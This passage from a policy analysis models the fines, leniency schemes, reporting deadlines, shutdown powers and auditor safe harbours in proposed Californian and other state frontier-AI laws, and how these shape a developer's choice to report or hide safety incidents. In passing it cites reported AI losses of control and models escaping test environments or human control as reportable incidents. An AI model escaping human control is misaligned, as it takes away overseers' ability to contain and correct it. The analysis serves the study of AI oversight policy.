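The example also assumes that the developer already knows about the incident. A Californian developer that never looked for one would pay 2f on average for its ten breaches, if not looking doesn't change the chance of detection. Under the current acts, ignorance saves it only 0.2f. Under daily counting, a developer that knows pays 10f, so ignorance saves it 8f. Daily counting, the design that punishes silence most, therefore also gives developers the strongest reason not to look. Legislators who adopted it would need a reporting deadline that doesn't depend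 on actual discovery, so that a developer that avoided looking would face the same 14f as one that hid what it found.

Most leniency schemes exclude the worst conduct, as the EPA does for repeated violations and serious harm. An exclusion prevents a reckless developer from getting a reduced fine, but it also removes that developer's reason to report. It may also deter a careful developer whose lawyers can't be sure whether the exclusion applies. With an 80 per cent reduction, a 2.5 per cent chance of losing the reduction makes silence cheaper than reporting, while with the single count the developer can tolerate a chance of about 13 per cent. A state that wants to exclude reckless conduct therefore needs a concealment fine large enough to make reporting cheaper even without a discount, which in this example means more than 40f.

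### AB 1

The wider definition of a critical safety incident in AB 1, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's ASSURE Act, hardly affects the example by itself. Staying silent costs the developer 2f if the law doesn't require a report and 2.2f if it does.

The effect is larger for a developer with many such incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control. If AB 1 made all such events reportable and a developer with ten broken promises hid 50 of them, a court could count 50 reporting violations without counting days. Silence would then cost 12f on average if the state uncovered all 50 together, so reporting would be cheaper.

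But a rule of one count per reported incident would backfire for the same developer, because 50 prompt reports would cost it 50f, while its ten breaches alone would cost 10f. The rule would have to charge for the number of incidents or breaches, whichever was smaller, and charge nothing for an incident that revealed no breach. It would also have to specify whether 50 escapes from the same faulty test environment count as one incident or 50.

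AB 1 would also shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or to one hour if lives are at imminent risk, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Officials would learn of dangers sooner, but if a state reduced penalties only for companies that met a 24-hour deadline, a developer that missed it by a few hours would face 11f for reporting and 2.2f for not reporting. The deadline for earning a reduction should therefore be longer than the deadline for reporting, and EPA, for example, allows 21 days.

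The state would also assign "embedded evaluators" to large developers, to provide independent oversight. If they raised the chance of detection from 20 to 50 per cent, the average cost of silence would more than double, to 5.5f, without any change in the fines. The developer would still stay silent, because reporting costs 10f. If the state also halved the fines for developers that report, reporting would cost 5f and the developer would report. With evaluators, the state could therefore offer a much smaller reduction than 80 per cent.

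The bill would define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, instead of one with more than $500 million in revenue. If its penalties still apply only to large developers, they would cover a well-funded start-up with few sales, which SB 53's penalties do not. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *RTFB*, a commentary on the new Californian bills, that AB 1 would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations.

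### SB 27 and the state's own recommendations

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day as AB 1. It would limit how much computing power developers can use to have AI improve itself. According to White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, developers would also have to publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide computing power between safety research and other work, and independent evaluators would verify the reports.

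Legislators could also require developers to declare in each monthly report that no reportable incident had occurred. Leaving an incident unreported for a year would then add 13 violations (12 false declarations and the missed deadline) and cost 4.6f on average, about twice as much as now but still less than half the cost of reporting.

Both bills followed recommendations that California's Government Operations Agency published in November 2026 after consulting outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency proposed that the state set baseline standards instead of the companies, and that companies undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of a model's development. It also recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order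 an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

State standards would stop a developer from limiting its underlying violations by promising less, but a long list of requirements could increase the number of breaches that a report reveals.

The shutdown power could matter more to a developer than any fine in the tables. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns about $55 million a day. Suppose all of that revenue depended on one model, which the state would shut down for a day if it learned of the incident. Reporting would then cost the company an extra $55 million, while silence would cost an extra $11 million on average, because the state has only a 20 per cent chance of finding out. This adds $44 million to the advantage of silence, compared with $7.8 million from the fines. No sensible state would promise to leave a dangerous model running in exchange for a report, so the only ways to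 offset this are to raise the chance of detection and to fine concealment more heavily. AB 1 has the same problem, because the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

Criminal liability could also discourage reporting. *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (Focal News, 2026), a local report, says the December bills include criminal penalties for developers whose models escape human control. If an escape became an offence, a developer that reported one would be admitting to that offence, even if it had kept all its promises.

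### The safe harbour for auditors

A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices. They want to avoid leaving a gap in liability. Their safe harbour would protect the people who examine a developer, so the developer in the example would still pay 10f if it reported.

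It would work through detection, since outsiders who don't fear being sued are more likely to look. How much they find depends on the depth of the audit. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and recommend the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, as a baseline. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. They can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet technically feasible. An audit at today's standard would therefore be unlikely to uncover an incident that managers were determined to hide.

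An audit may still find the underlying violations. From 2028, Illinois auditors must identify material deviations from the act's requirements, and the developer must send a redacted copy of the report to the attorney general, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Breaches that an auditor has already found no longer affect the developer's decision whether to report. But if the auditor has found nine of the ten, reporting still adds 1f to the developer's costs, while silence adds only 0.4f. The developer has reason to report only if the auditor has found all ten.

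### The federal-standard clauses

All three state laws let a developer meet its reporting duty by following a designated federal standard, but Wilson Sonsini found that Illinois sets a stricter test for that standard. The clause covers only incident reporting in California and New York, while in Illinois the standard must also match the act's requirements on risk assessment and independent audits. A federal rule that dealt only with incident reports might therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois.

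If one federal report satisfied several states, a developer would have fewer deadlines to meet. Each state's attorney general could still sue over the developer's broken promises, and missing the federal deadline would violate the law of every state where the developer had chosen to rely on the standard.

These clauses come closest to addressing how to count violations, but they don't settle whether a developer missing three of the federal requirements has committed one violation or three.

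None of the other proposals clearly deals with counting. The published summary of AB 1 does not mention the size of its fines, a cap or a unit of violation, and neither does White's account of SB 27. According to Mowshowitz, the penalty provisions are in section 11 of AB 1 and section 6 of SB 27, and legislators could define a violation there when the session starts in January 2027. The governor's announcement of the November recommendations does not mention fines, and the safe harbour for auditors is unrelated to them. California's Department of Justice, which would argue about the count in court, co-sponsors both bills and is therefore well placed to propose a definition.

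### What each side would accept

Critics of mounting penalties would probably accept the single count, the 80 per cent reduction, the cap for developers that report and a broad bar on using reports as evidence. They would object to daily counting because managers could not predict the total and because it gives developers a strong incentive not to learn about incidents. A cap on every total would give critics the certainty they want, but it fails their own test because the developer in the example hides the incident at any cap level.

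Supporters of large penalties would reject the overall cap, and most would reject the single count, because ten broken promises would bring only one fine. They would welcome daily counting, embedded evaluators and a large fixed fine for concealment. The 80 per cent reduction should trouble them less than its size suggests, because the developer would still pay 2f for the breaches, compared with the 2.2f it now expects to pay. They have more to gain from a design that halves the fine for reporting and counts silence as 20 violations. Critics could accept that design too if the law stated the number 20 in advance.

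People who think fines matter less than definitions and confidentiality would prefer AB 1's wider definition to any of these designs. They could reasonably ask that a penalty reduction also cover incidents the law does not require companies to report. A developer that volunteers such an incident today would pay 10f, while one that keeps quiet would pay 2f on average. If voluntary reports were treated as a single count, the developer that came forward would pay 1f.

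They would also point out that a reduction limited to the frontier AI act would leave claims under other laws in place. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, as well as restitution and any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua.
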